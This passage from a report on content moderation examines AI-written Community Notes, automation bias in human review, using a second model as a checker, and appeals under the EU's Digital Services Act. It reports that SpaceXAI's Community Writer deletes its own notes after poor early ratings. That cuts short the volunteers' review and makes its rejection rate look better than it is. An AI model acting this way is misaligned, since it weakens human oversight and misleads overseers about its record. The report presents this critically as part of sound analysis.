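| Li and Bakker, November 2025 to January 2026 | 1,614 from one program | 13.1% | 18.0% |

R Street Institute compared all AI notes with all human notes, but people can write about any post, while AI writers get posts that other users have already questioned. About 18% of the human notes said the post was not misleading, and X cannot show those notes. Leaving them out would raise the human rate to about 11%, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

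Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison, using AI and human notes on the same posts. But most of the human notes came first and had gathered more ratings (a median of 51, against 22 for the AI notes), so Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18, and the difference in how many would have been shown was not statistically significant. AI notes are probably at least as good as human ones by the raters' standard, but their advantage is much smaller than it appears from the R Street Institute's figures.

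The AI notes' advantage was also uneven across the political spectrum. Raters in the centre and on the left scored AI notes about 0.1 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. For raters on the right, Li and Bakker's model implies an advantage of only about 0.01. That is too small to count as winning over both sides, although the AI notes did no worse than human notes with anyone except, perhaps, the most extreme raters.

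The main limitation of these studies is that they measure raters' approval rather than accuracy. Raters who found fault with a note called it incorrect about equally often whether a program or a person had written it (24.0% and 22.6%), even though they thought the program's notes were better sourced and less biased. A polite tone and good sources may make a wrong note more convincing. The Community Writer learns from past ratings, so it could easily get better at pleasing raters without becoming more accurate. For human-written notes, Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of a sample about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. The same kind of expert check on AI notes would be more useful than another comparison of ratings.

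AI writers have sped up fact-checking less than one might expect. The Community Writer proposed its note first on 60% of the posts where somebody else also proposed one. But half the posts in its largest stream were already more than three hours old, since users had to question them before they reached the software. Raters then need time, and R Street Institute found that notes that reached a decision took a median of 6.0 hours if AI had written them and 6.3 hours if a person had. Grok answers in seconds because nobody has to approve what it says, which also allowed its answer about the protest footage to be published.

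Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI began writing notes. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with an approved note had no human-written proposal, and 30% had no AI-written one, so AI and human writers seem to cover partly different posts. These figures come from the company that runs the system, but it publishes the underlying data and the program's code.

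Most doubtful posts still get no note. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample of requests to Grok ever displayed one, and 84.4% had no proposed note. Those posts date from early 2026, before much of the growth in AI notes, so the share with notes may be higher now. Writing more notes will only partly help, because 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes in R Street Institute's data were still waiting for enough ratings or for agreement between the two sides.

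The Community Writer deletes its own notes when early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteer raters some work, but it also lets the software cut short the human judgment that is supposed to control it. It also makes a low rejection rate look better than it is, because deleted notes can't go on to be rejected.

Control over what raters see has quickly become concentrated. Indicator reported that AI writers produced about 11% of approved notes in December 2025 and 18% in early January, and that eight bots were writing half of all X's notes by May. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 52% of approved notes. SpaceXAI cannot publish a note without the volunteers' approval, but its software now determines which corrections many of them consider.

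The volunteers may also leave. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated how Community Notes would have developed without Grok and found that contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. But R Street Institute, looking at a later period, found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output rose sharply. Writers are easier to replace than raters, because an AI note that nobody rates stays hidden, and each approved AI note took about 304 ratings.

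## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

A reviewer who checks software's decisions can miss an error or overrule a correct decision. Whether review reduces errors depends on how often each happens and how often the software errs.

Call the software's error rate e. Reviewers catch a share c of its errors and wrongly reverse a share h of its correct decisions. After review, the share of decisions that are wrong is

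e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

The errors left after review are those that reviewers miss plus those they add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers catch 50% of errors and wrongly reverse 2% of correct decisions. If they check every decision by a system with a 3% error rate, they remove 1.5 percentage points of error and add about 1.9, so the error rate rises to about 3.4%. If they check only contested decisions, 30% of which are wrong, the error rate among those decisions falls to about 16.4%.

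Review reduces errors only if e is above a break-even point:

e = h / (c + h)

These reviewers add more errors than they remove when the software's error rate is below 3.8%. Even if they caught every error, they would still add more than they removed at error rates below 2%, as long as they kept reversing 2% of the software's correct decisions.

Like precision and recall, the formula counts all errors equally. Reviewers who save a few people from losing their accounts but also restore some spam may be worth having even if the total number of errors rises.

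### People who follow a wrong answer

Automation bias lowers c, because people who defer to a wrong answer do not correct it. Si, Goyal and colleagues measured this bias in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), using 80 crowdworkers in five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw a short explanation from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which included a verdict.

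People who read the model's explanations judged 87% of claims correctly when the explanation was right, but only 35% when it was wrong, which is worse than guessing. On the claims with wrong explanations, people with no help got 49% right, and people who read the passages got 54%. Overall, readers of explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 78% for the model alone. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so there is little sign that the wrong ones made them suspicious.

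The people who did catch a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, the model rejected a claim about where a judge died and was buried, then listed facts that supported it. The groups were small and the model is old. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their remaining errors harder to catch.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's output cause the problem. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and a separate AI model checked the same sentences. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different amounts of the checking model's work. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which that model had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time.

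People with no help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them search results and quotations from web pages, without the model's reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3%, and was the only form of help that improved it significantly. People who saw the verdict together with its reasoning or a confidence score did worse than unaided people on the sentences the model had got wrong, even though the interface warned them in several places that the information could be misleading.

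The experiment closest to moderation is *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, in which Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied 450 people reporting illegal posts. Each participant saw a feed of twelve posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law, and had to choose which provision each illegal post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested provision with a brief reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. For everyone who had help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong by design about the other.

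When the AI was wrong, 46% of the people who saw a single suggestion chose the right provision, compared with 74% of those who saw the pros and cons. When it was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The most damaging errors were plausible ones, such as suggesting the law on incitement for a post that was hate speech. People rejected provisions unrelated to the post much more easily. Platform reviewers are therefore likely to miss plausible errors, which are the kind that good software tends to make.

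The improvement was limited to the choice of provision. People who saw pros and cons did not write better reasons for their reports. When the AI's suggestion was too broad, 91.7% of them still chose a severe penalty such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, though that difference was not statistically significant either.

The participants were also ordinary users with no training in moderation. Sekwenz and colleagues excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often reviewers would remove such posts. Many provisions in the pros-and-cons version had only weak or placeholder arguments, which may have made the right answer easier to find.

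### Rough values for c and h

The three experiments give rough values for the formula. In the table, c is the share of cases people got right when the AI was wrong, and h is the share they got wrong when the AI was right. Some groups never saw the AI's verdict, so for them a "reversal" only means an answer different from the AI's.

| Experiment | What people saw | c | h | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
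| Si and colleagues | Explanation with a verdict | 35% | 13% | 27% |
| Si and colleagues | Passages only | 54% | 21% | 28% |
| Si and colleagues | Arguments for both sides | 56% | 27% | 33% |
| Jain and colleagues | No help | 62% | 29% | 32% |
| Jain and colleagues | Evidence without a verdict | 64% | 21% | 24% |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | One suggestion | 46% | 13% | 22% |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | Pros and cons | 74% | 18% | 20% |

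In every row, the AI would have to be wrong in at least about a fifth of cases before these people improved on it. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 22% of the claims, below the 27% in the top row, so its readers did worse than the model alone. The Google model was wrong on 39.5% of its low-confidence sentences, well above the 24% threshold for people with evidence, so they did better than the model.

These figures don't apply to a whole platform, because the cases were hard. Most people would wrongly reverse the removal of a recognisably explicit photograph less than 13% of the time. The table is a better guide to the doubtful cases that platforms send to people, where the software probably does err often. It still suggests that h is large enough to matter, though h gets much less attention than automation bias.

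The last two rows also show that the best design depends on how often the AI is wrong. People who saw one suggestion caught fewer errors than people who saw pros and cons, but they also rejected fewer correct answers. Taken at face value, the figures imply that showing pros and cons leads to fewer errors overall only when the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases.

### What happens on average

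*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. A g of 0.5 means that one group did better by half a standard deviation on average.

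People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as most moderators do. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in a review queue.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. This is probably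 because people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment, though the meta-analysis did not test this directly.

Those studies mostly involved older kinds of AI. A follow-up in *AutoAnalysis* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from 171 comparisons because most experiments didn't measure the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Individual numbers may therefore be wrong, but the overall pattern matches the earlier studies.

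Whether human review improves moderation depends on whether reviewers judge the cases they receive better than the software does. If Meta is right that its models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, having those reviewers approve the models' decisions would probably make the decisions worse.

### Seconds per case, quotas, languages and distress

The people in these experiments had far more time than many moderators get. Crowdworkers took about a minute per claim when they read ChatGPT's explanations and two and a half minutes when they read the Wikipedia passages. Jain and colleagues' participants took about four minutes per rating on the difficult sentences. The workloads that Wagner described left moderators about 14 seconds per item, which is too little time to read the Wikipedia passages.

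A quota can also limit corrections directly. Suppose a moderator must finish 2,000 items in eight hours, and approving the software's decision takes 10 seconds while overturning it takes a minute. The moderator then has time to overturn at most 176 decisions. If 240 are wrong, c cannot exceed 73%, even if the moderator recognises every error immediately. These times are invented, but any system in which disagreeing takes longer than agreeing has a similar limit.

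Moderators have the advantage of more practice than most experimental participants. When Jain and colleagues used the same pool of people for a later round, unaided accuracy over the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. An experienced moderator may recognise in seconds what a crowdworker needs a minute to work out, but practice helps much less when the moderator has no time to watch the video being reviewed.

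Human review also helps little when the moderator doesn't know the language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system that ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much engagement they got in their first ten minutes, then sent the highest-ranked ones to human moderators. For German, roughly 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most users' engagement with hate speech. Arabic needed at least ten times as many for the same result. On average across languages, 38% of the tweets that the software scored as most hateful were merely offensive, using profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. The reviewer's main job here is to tell offensive tweets from hateful ones, which takes a good command of the language and often of the dialect.

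The work also distresses moderators, including those in Kenya who reported post-traumatic stress. This could easily affect their accuracy. For example, a moderator who mutes a violent video to get through it may not hear the narrator condemning the violence. But the evidence that moderators suffer is much stronger than the evidence about how many errors they miss as a result. *HateBuffer* (2025) presents a tool that softens hate speech before a moderator reads it. Such tools need careful testing because the exact wording sometimes determines whether a post breaks the rule.

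On some platforms, people still have to view hate speech despite automation. According to X's transparency report for 2024, which *HateBuffer* cites, software alone handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech.

### The speech in Pakistan's parliament

The formula assumes that somebody knows the right answer, but that answer can be hard to determine. Two of Meta's reviewers, for example, disagreed about the video of a Pakistani politician calling for public officials, including himself, to be hanged. He spoke in May 2023, during a political crisis, and a news outlet's post of the speech was shared about 20,000 times.

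If Meta had asked only one reviewer, the result would have depended on which one got the case. If Meta's specialists and the Oversight Board were right to leave the video up, one of the two ordinary reviewers caught the software's error. The software's 45 flags add little evidence that the video should have been removed, because software that misclassifies a speech once is likely to do so again.

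A reviewer who knew the politics at the time would more easily recognise that a politician volunteering for his own hanging was speaking rhetorically. This is a good argument for using specialist reviewers, but one case cannot show how often they do better.

### What helps reviewers catch more errors

Platforms can ask reviewers to decide before they see the software's answer. Jain and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which this reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. The idea is sensible, but those experiments were not about moderation. Reviewing this way takes more effort because reviewers can no longer just agree with the software. Their initial answers also help anyone checking for rubber-stamping, because they show how often reviewers disagree with the software when they judge independently.

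There is better evidence for giving reviewers more context. In the DeepMind experiment, showing people quotations and search results helped them, and they did no worse when the model was wrong. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to point out only what an existing recommendation has overlooked. They rewarded the model when the details it picked out would allow a better decision than the recommendation alone. If a classifier had already taken account of a slur, for example, the model would get no reward for repeating the slur but might get one for pointing out that the user was quoting someone. In a moderation experiment whose plan they had registered in advance, they found that these details improved people's decisions.

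However, adding more information can undo the benefit of evidence. In Si and colleagues' study, people who saw both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation were right 43% of the time on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. In Jain and colleagues' later round, the more practised participants no longer gained anything from the quotations, and they did significantly worse when they saw the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence. A platform would have to keep testing its review screen as its moderators gain experience.

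Showing people arguments for both sides has had mixed results. It helped a great deal in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment. Among Si and colleagues' crowdworkers, it raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. In DeepMind's experiment, people did about as well as if they had seen nothing. The two arguments together were twice as long as any other version, and many participants may have ignored them.

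None of these experiments varied how much time people had, so the case for giving reviewers more time rests mainly on common sense. Si and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long people took and how accurate they were. People may have spent longer on the claims they found hardest, so extra time may still help, but a longer minimum time per case would not guarantee better decisions.

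The evidence for specialists is also indirect. It comes from the finding that people add most when they are better than the AI, and from the gains with practice. *AutoAnalysis* also found that crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did.

The evidence is stronger for having several people judge the same case. When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote among several ordinary participants, accuracy on the low-confidence sentences rose from 75.1% for individuals to 84.5%. But this multiplies the labour, so a platform could do it only for a small share of cases.

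### Choosing what people see

In the DeepMind experiment, people reviewed only the sentences on which the model had low confidence. The AI alone judged 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly. When people voted on the 280 low-confidence sentences instead, overall accuracy rose to 89.3% without help and 91.3% with evidence. With evidence, people therefore removed more than a quarter of the errors by reviewing about 15% of the sentences. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, and some participants had practised in earlier rounds.

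The benefit of sending cases to people according to the model's confidence has also been hard to repeat on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 participants, on tasks ranging from difficult science questions to spotting deception. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to only 69.3%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which cases needed a person.

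Dividing a case into parts worked better for some tasks. The AI answered the parts where its confidence was high, and people answered the rest. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on the hardest questions about long texts but did not rise on the deception tasks. Xu and colleagues suspect that splitting up a conversation preserves its subject but loses the signs that somebody is lying. Splitting up a case might cause the same difficulty for moderators judging threats or sarcasm. Software could still help by transcribing and translating a video while a person judges the whole of it.

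### A second model in place of the reviewer

If people catch so few errors, a platform might do better to have another model check the decisions, and Xu and colleagues' results support this more than adding people. GPT-5-mini was wrong on about 31% of the items. The human majority was right on less than a third of those, or 8.9% of all items. On the questions the model was least sure of, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% when they saw its two most likely answers, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of that gain came from adopting the model's correct answers, and the gain on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant.

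*Content Moderation by LLM* had already collected several claims that language models match or beat human labellers, including OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 with human moderators. Jain and colleagues also mention a model trained to criticise other AI output. It did better than individual people, and working with them did not improve its results. A second model has time to read the whole thread in any language it handles, and it doesn't get tired or distressed. It seems quite likely that a good one would now catch more errors than a moderator with 14 seconds, at least on ordinary cases. But testing this would require giving a model and working moderators the same set of wrong moderation decisions, which these studies did not do.

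The main objection to checking one model with another is that both may make the same mistakes. In one study cited in *Content Moderation by LLM*, 86.9% of GPT-3.5's errors were misses. If the checking model is lenient in the same way, it will approve most of what the original model missed. Using a model from a different company should help, but *AutoAnalysis*, which used a second model family to check its own data, warns that different families can still make similar errors.

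Suppose two models each make the wrong decision in 5% of cases, and the platform sends every disagreement to a person.

| | Models err independently | Second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so nobody looks | 0.25% | 3% |
| Models disagree, so a person decides | 9.5% | 4% |

If the models share many of their errors, fewer cases go to people and the system looks more reliable, but the share of errors that nobody sees is twelve times as high. To discover this, the platform needs people to check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, because examining the disagreements won't reveal it. Those people need enough time and knowledge to do better than the models.

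## Whether appeals make platforms answer for their decisions

Platforms in the European Union have reversed almost 50 million of their own moderation decisions since the DSA began to apply, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That is 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through the platforms' own complaint systems. The reversals helped many people by restoring their posts or accounts. But the platforms judged these complaints themselves, so the reversals don't show that they answer to anyone else.

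### Who complains

The reversal rate may have risen since. In the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard adds up the very large platforms' standardised reports for the second half of 2025 and puts the rate at 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. These figures are provisional because they are one blogger's sums of self-reported data.

The total also combines very different businesses. By Maynard's count, the clothing marketplace SHEIN reversed 93.5% of contested decisions, TikTok 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without giving the outcomes. If Google rejected them all, the overall reversal rate would be 28%, and if it granted them all, 56%. The apparent rise from 30% to 39% is therefore weak evidence that platforms have become either more careless or more willing to admit mistakes.

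A low rate is equally ambiguous, because YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok or may be less willing to reverse its decisions. The DSA lets platforms temporarily stop handling complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard found that YouTube reported about 1.5 million such suspensions in six months, against 7 million complaints. Even if suspended users had filed every complaint, they would have averaged fewer than five each, which is a low bar for "frequently". YouTube may count complaints and suspensions differently, but a regulator should ask it to explain the figures.

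Most restrictions never lead to a complaint. Meta submitted about 237 million statements of reasons for Facebook and Instagram in those six months, and Maynard's figures imply about 15 million complaints on the two services, or one for every 15 restrictions. Some complaints came from people whose reports Meta had rejected, so the share of restrictions that users contested was lower. Some users who didn't complain knew they had broken a rule, while others presumably didn't see the notice or didn't expect to win.

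### Whether a person decided

In an ordinary dispute, the DSA requires a platform to involve staff only at the complaint stage, but the public cannot tell how often staff decide complaints. Platforms must publish the number of complaints, the grounds, the outcomes and the median time to a decision, but not how many complaints a person examined. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the largest platforms must also describe their moderation teams' qualifications and languages, but these descriptions don't show what share of complaints the teams reviewed. The published information therefore doesn't show how many of the 50 million reversals were made by software.

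Two cases that reached Meta's Oversight Board show that a platform can reject an appeal without a person reviewing it. During the war in Gaza in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence score at which its classifiers removed posts from the region. In one case, its software then removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital. The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal. According to the Oversight Board, both decisions were based on a classifier score.

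In the other case, an Instagram account posted an AI-generated nude image resembling an Indian public figure. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), a user reported it as pornography, and Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours because nobody had reviewed it. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case.

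These cases concerned Meta's worldwide system and don't show that it breached the DSA. They do show that users who appeal may not get a new judgment, because the platform can rely on the same score again.

### Outside bodies

A user whose complaint the platform rejects can go to a certified dispute body. There are now nine, in eight member states. The platform pays for the procedure, and most of the bodies charge users nothing. Very few users do this. Maynard counts 14,989 outside disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The more relevant rate is about one for every 1,840 complaints that platforms rejected, of which there were roughly 27.6 million.

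The other 1,839 users were not necessarily satisfied. Thomas Hughes, who runs a dispute body in Ireland called Appeals Centre Europe, blames the platforms for failing to tell users about the right. In an interview with Jahangir (2025), published as *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, he said he thought the biggest reason some platforms attract so many more disputes than others was how clearly they advertise it. Paddy Leerssen, who studies the DSA, recalled in the same interview that Facebook had made it harder than its competitors did to file notices under an earlier German law, and had received many times fewer.

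When users do get there, they usually win, but how often depends on which cases one counts.

| Decisions | Period | Number | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own complaint systems (European Commission) | First two years of the DSA | 165 million | 30% |
| Outside bodies, closed cases on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok (European Commission) | First half of 2025 | over 1,800 disputes reviewed | 52% |
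| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| User Rights, a German body, all concluded cases | 2025 | not given here | 84.4% |
| User Rights, cases with a substantive legal review | 2025 | not given here | 72.1% |

The difference between 88% and 59% comes from default decisions. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour without seeing it. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records 7,378 such decisions, 72% of the Centre's total. User Rights has the same difficulty. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in disputes over restricted content that a platform was supposed to supply, 66% of decisions were based on missing information,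 and nearly all of those favoured the user. Two of its authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that outside review is needed.

A default decision is good evidence that the platform failed to explain itself to the body reviewing its decision, but no evidence that it made a mistake about the post. Maynard's figure of 85.5% for outside decisions against platforms probably includes many defaults, so it would be wrong to read it as an error rate.

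Even the 59% figure needs careful interpretation. The Centre can read a post that is still online through its link, but it depends on the platform to supply a post that has been removed. It therefore made default decisions, without seeing the content, in about a third of disputes over content left up and about two thirds of those over removed content. Of the 2,907 decisions in which it saw the content, more than 2,100 were about posts that somebody wanted removed. About half of the 2,907 decisions (1,433) were about alleged hate speech that a platform had left up, and the Centre disagreed with the platform on 70% of those.

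For removed posts alone, the Centre disagreed with the platform in 52% of nearly 600 cases. This figure is more relevant to wrongful removal, though it covers only people who took their case to a dispute body. The Centre judges posts by the platform's own policies, with some regard to human rights, so the figure is a poor measure of how much lawful speech platforms take down.

The gap is worst for account suspensions, which made up 44% of the eligible disputes, or more than 5,000 cases. The Centre had received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 of them. It asks platforms for the last post that led to the suspension. Platforms have replied that they can't find it, sent the text of the user's profile instead, or argued that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21, which the Centre disputes. The Centre sided with the user in about a third of the few suspensions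 it could examine, a lower share than for single posts, but nobody can tell whether that rate would hold for the rest.

Some of these failures have technical causes. Hughes told Jahangir that platforms sometimes cannot find a post from the details they had agreed were sufficient. Others are legal disputes. YouTube said that the Centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards. Hughes called this misleading because Meta, TikTok and Pinterest had all signed data-sharing agreements with the Centre. YouTube has since begun to send it content.

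### Whether platforms do what the bodies recommend

The outside bodies' decisions aren't binding, so a user who wins a case may still not get an account back. The Commission's press release nonetheless describes the 52% of cases that users won in early 2025 as "restoring content and accounts".

User Rights tracks what happens afterwards. By its broadest measure, the platform's handling of the post ended up consistent with the body's view in 64.9% of cases, including close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. These figures are higher because they include cases in which the body agreed with the platform, which then had nothing to do. By a narrower measure, complainants got what they asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta's services.

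The gap between TikTok and Meta is far too large to be due to chance, but the two may attract different disputes, and a dispute over a missing account is harder to settle than one over a video. Appeals Centre Europe can't confirm the pattern from its own cases, because platforms don't consistently tell it whether they have followed its decisions. It does report that both companies have complied in some cases. TikTok accepted its finding that a suspended Romanian user's post did not degrade anyone. Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute. The nipples in the image were already blurred, as Meta's rules require.

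Platforms sometimes reverse a decision as soon as an outside body contacts them. User Rights, one such body, starts each case by forwarding the user's explanation and inviting the platform to reconsider, and 35.8% of its completed cases ended at that stage. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another, Eder and colleagues report. If those users had already complained to the platform and lost, the internal process had missed errors that the company could recognise once an outside body was involved. This is probably the strongest argument for outside review as it now works, and it doesn't depend on the body having any power to compel platforms to act.

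### The Colombian police cartoon

Platforms can also reverse many decisions on appeal without changing the system that made them. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes this most clearly.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest as a comment. The cartoon, which showed three officers with batons beating a person on the ground, broke none of Meta's rules. But at some point a reviewer added it to a matching bank for criminal organisations, and Meta's software began removing every copy it found. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters that kind of bank, so presumably two people made the same mistake.

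The software flagged the user's comment in January 2022, sixteen months after it was posted, and Meta removed it, saying that the cartoon supported a criminal organisation. Three people had seen the comment and nobody had reported it. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal, this time saying that the cartoon incited violence. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

Of the people who posted the same image, 215 appealed, and reviewers granted 210 of those appeals (98%). The user whose case reached the Board was among the five who lost.

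The reviewers who handled the appeals were nearly always right, but the image stayed in the bank, so each successful appeal restored one post while the software kept removing others. Meta had an alarm for this situation, and it alerted an engineering team to the number of removals and successful appeals around the time the user's comment came down. A month later, when the Board raised the case, nobody had reviewed the image. Meta only then took it out of the bank, restored the remaining posts and lifted the penalties on the accounts.

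Meta could have seen the problem long before the 210th reversal. Suppose reviewers wrongly restore one in ten posts that break a rule. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of five successful appeals in a row over a violating image is one in 100,000. The mistakes wouldn't be fully independent, because different reviewers may misjudge the same image for the same reason, but pausing the matching and having a specialist look at one image would take little effort.

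Only Meta and the Board know how many posts the software removed. Meta took a long time to verify the number, then barred the Board from publishing it, saying it didn't accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. That objection is weak. The public could have learned from the number how much damage one bad entry did, even though it wouldn't measure the quality of the whole system, and Meta could have added context. The 215 appeals cover only the removals that users contested.

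The Board asked Meta to reassess banked images that draw many successful appeals, to set time limits for removing mistaken entries, and to publish error rates for the banks under each policy. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in June 2023, Meta accepted the first request in part. Some of its teams were adopting an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a group of matched posts after a small number of successful appeals so that people can review the group again. Some established banks already flagged heavily appealed items within 48 hours. Meta promised time limit standards for each bank, but no common standard.

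Meta refused to publish the error rates. It argued that figures for one component could confuse people, since a later step may correct an earlier error. This is true of some errors, but in the Colombian case the later step corrected the decisions on 210 posts without fixing the error behind them. Without the rates, outsiders have to rely on Meta's claim that the circuit breaker works.

### What else the Board has obtained

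The Board can order Meta to restore or remove the post it is reviewing. Meta must respond to the Board's wider recommendations but may decline them. The Board says several of these recommendations have changed Meta's products. After the Board complained that Meta kept removing posts that condemned or mocked hate speech, Meta let people who appeal say that their post was, for example, a joke or an attempt to raise awareness. In February 2024, more than seven million people appealed against removals under the hate-speech rules. Eight in ten used the new option, and about a third of those chose "it was a joke".

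Meta also began to warn users when its software flags a post they are about to publish as possibly breaking a rule, so that they can edit it first. More than 100 million pieces of content triggered the warning over twelve weeks in 2023. Meta introduced it in response to a case in which it had removed a Russian opposition supporter's comment over the single word "cowardly". The warning differs slightly from the Board's recommendation, which was that Meta tell users when it removes a post over one such word or phrase, so that they can edit and repost it.

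These are real changes, and no individual appeal to a moderator would have produced them. But the Board's figures show only how many people used the features, not whether Meta's decisions became more accurate. Six million people explained their posts, which matters only if a person or an automated system takes those explanations into account.

The Board also depends on choosing the right cases. Meta corrected the Colombian cartoon and removed the Indian image because the Board had selected them. Meta had already added a similar image of an American public figure to a bank after press reports about it. There had been no such reports about the Indian image, and Meta added it to a bank only when the Board asked. People who are not famous and whose cases are not selected get the ordinary process.

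### The Commission and Meta's appeal form

The Commission has more power than the Board because it can fine a company, and it has used formal proceedings, opened on 30 April 2024, to change how Meta handles complaints. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced the provisional view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that users seemed unable to give explanations when they appealed. The Commission also objected to confusing designs in the forms for reporting illegal content.

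This seems inconsistent with the Board's claim that millions of people were already adding context to their appeals. Those people were probably picking reasons such as "it was a joke" from a menu, which gives much less context than explaining the joke. The nurse whose photograph shows how to check for lumps might find an option for raising awareness, but she couldn't attach the course handout.

On 30 November 2026, the Commission ended this part of the case by making promises from Meta legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out. Users will get a text box to explain an appeal and will be able to attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Starting a report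 of illegal content will take two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. In June 2025, the Commission had accepted binding promises from the marketplace AliExpress that also covered its complaint system.

Meta's commitments are a clear improvement, and they are binding, so the Commission can penalise Meta for breaking them. But if Meta uses its full four months, it will introduce the text box almost three years after the case opened. Because the Commission accepted the commitments, it did not have to rule on whether Meta had broken the law, so other platforms have no decision to compare their own forms with.

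None of the changes reported so far determines who reads what users write in their appeals. A careful explanation and three files give a reviewer much more information than a classifier score, but they also take longer to read, and a platform that wants to save time could have a language model read them instead. Whether that would satisfy Article 20(6) depends on what supervision by staff means, which is still disputed.

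### Whether users find appeals fair

People might value an appeal or a human judge even when neither changes the result, but the experimental evidence for this is weaker than supporters of human review might hope.

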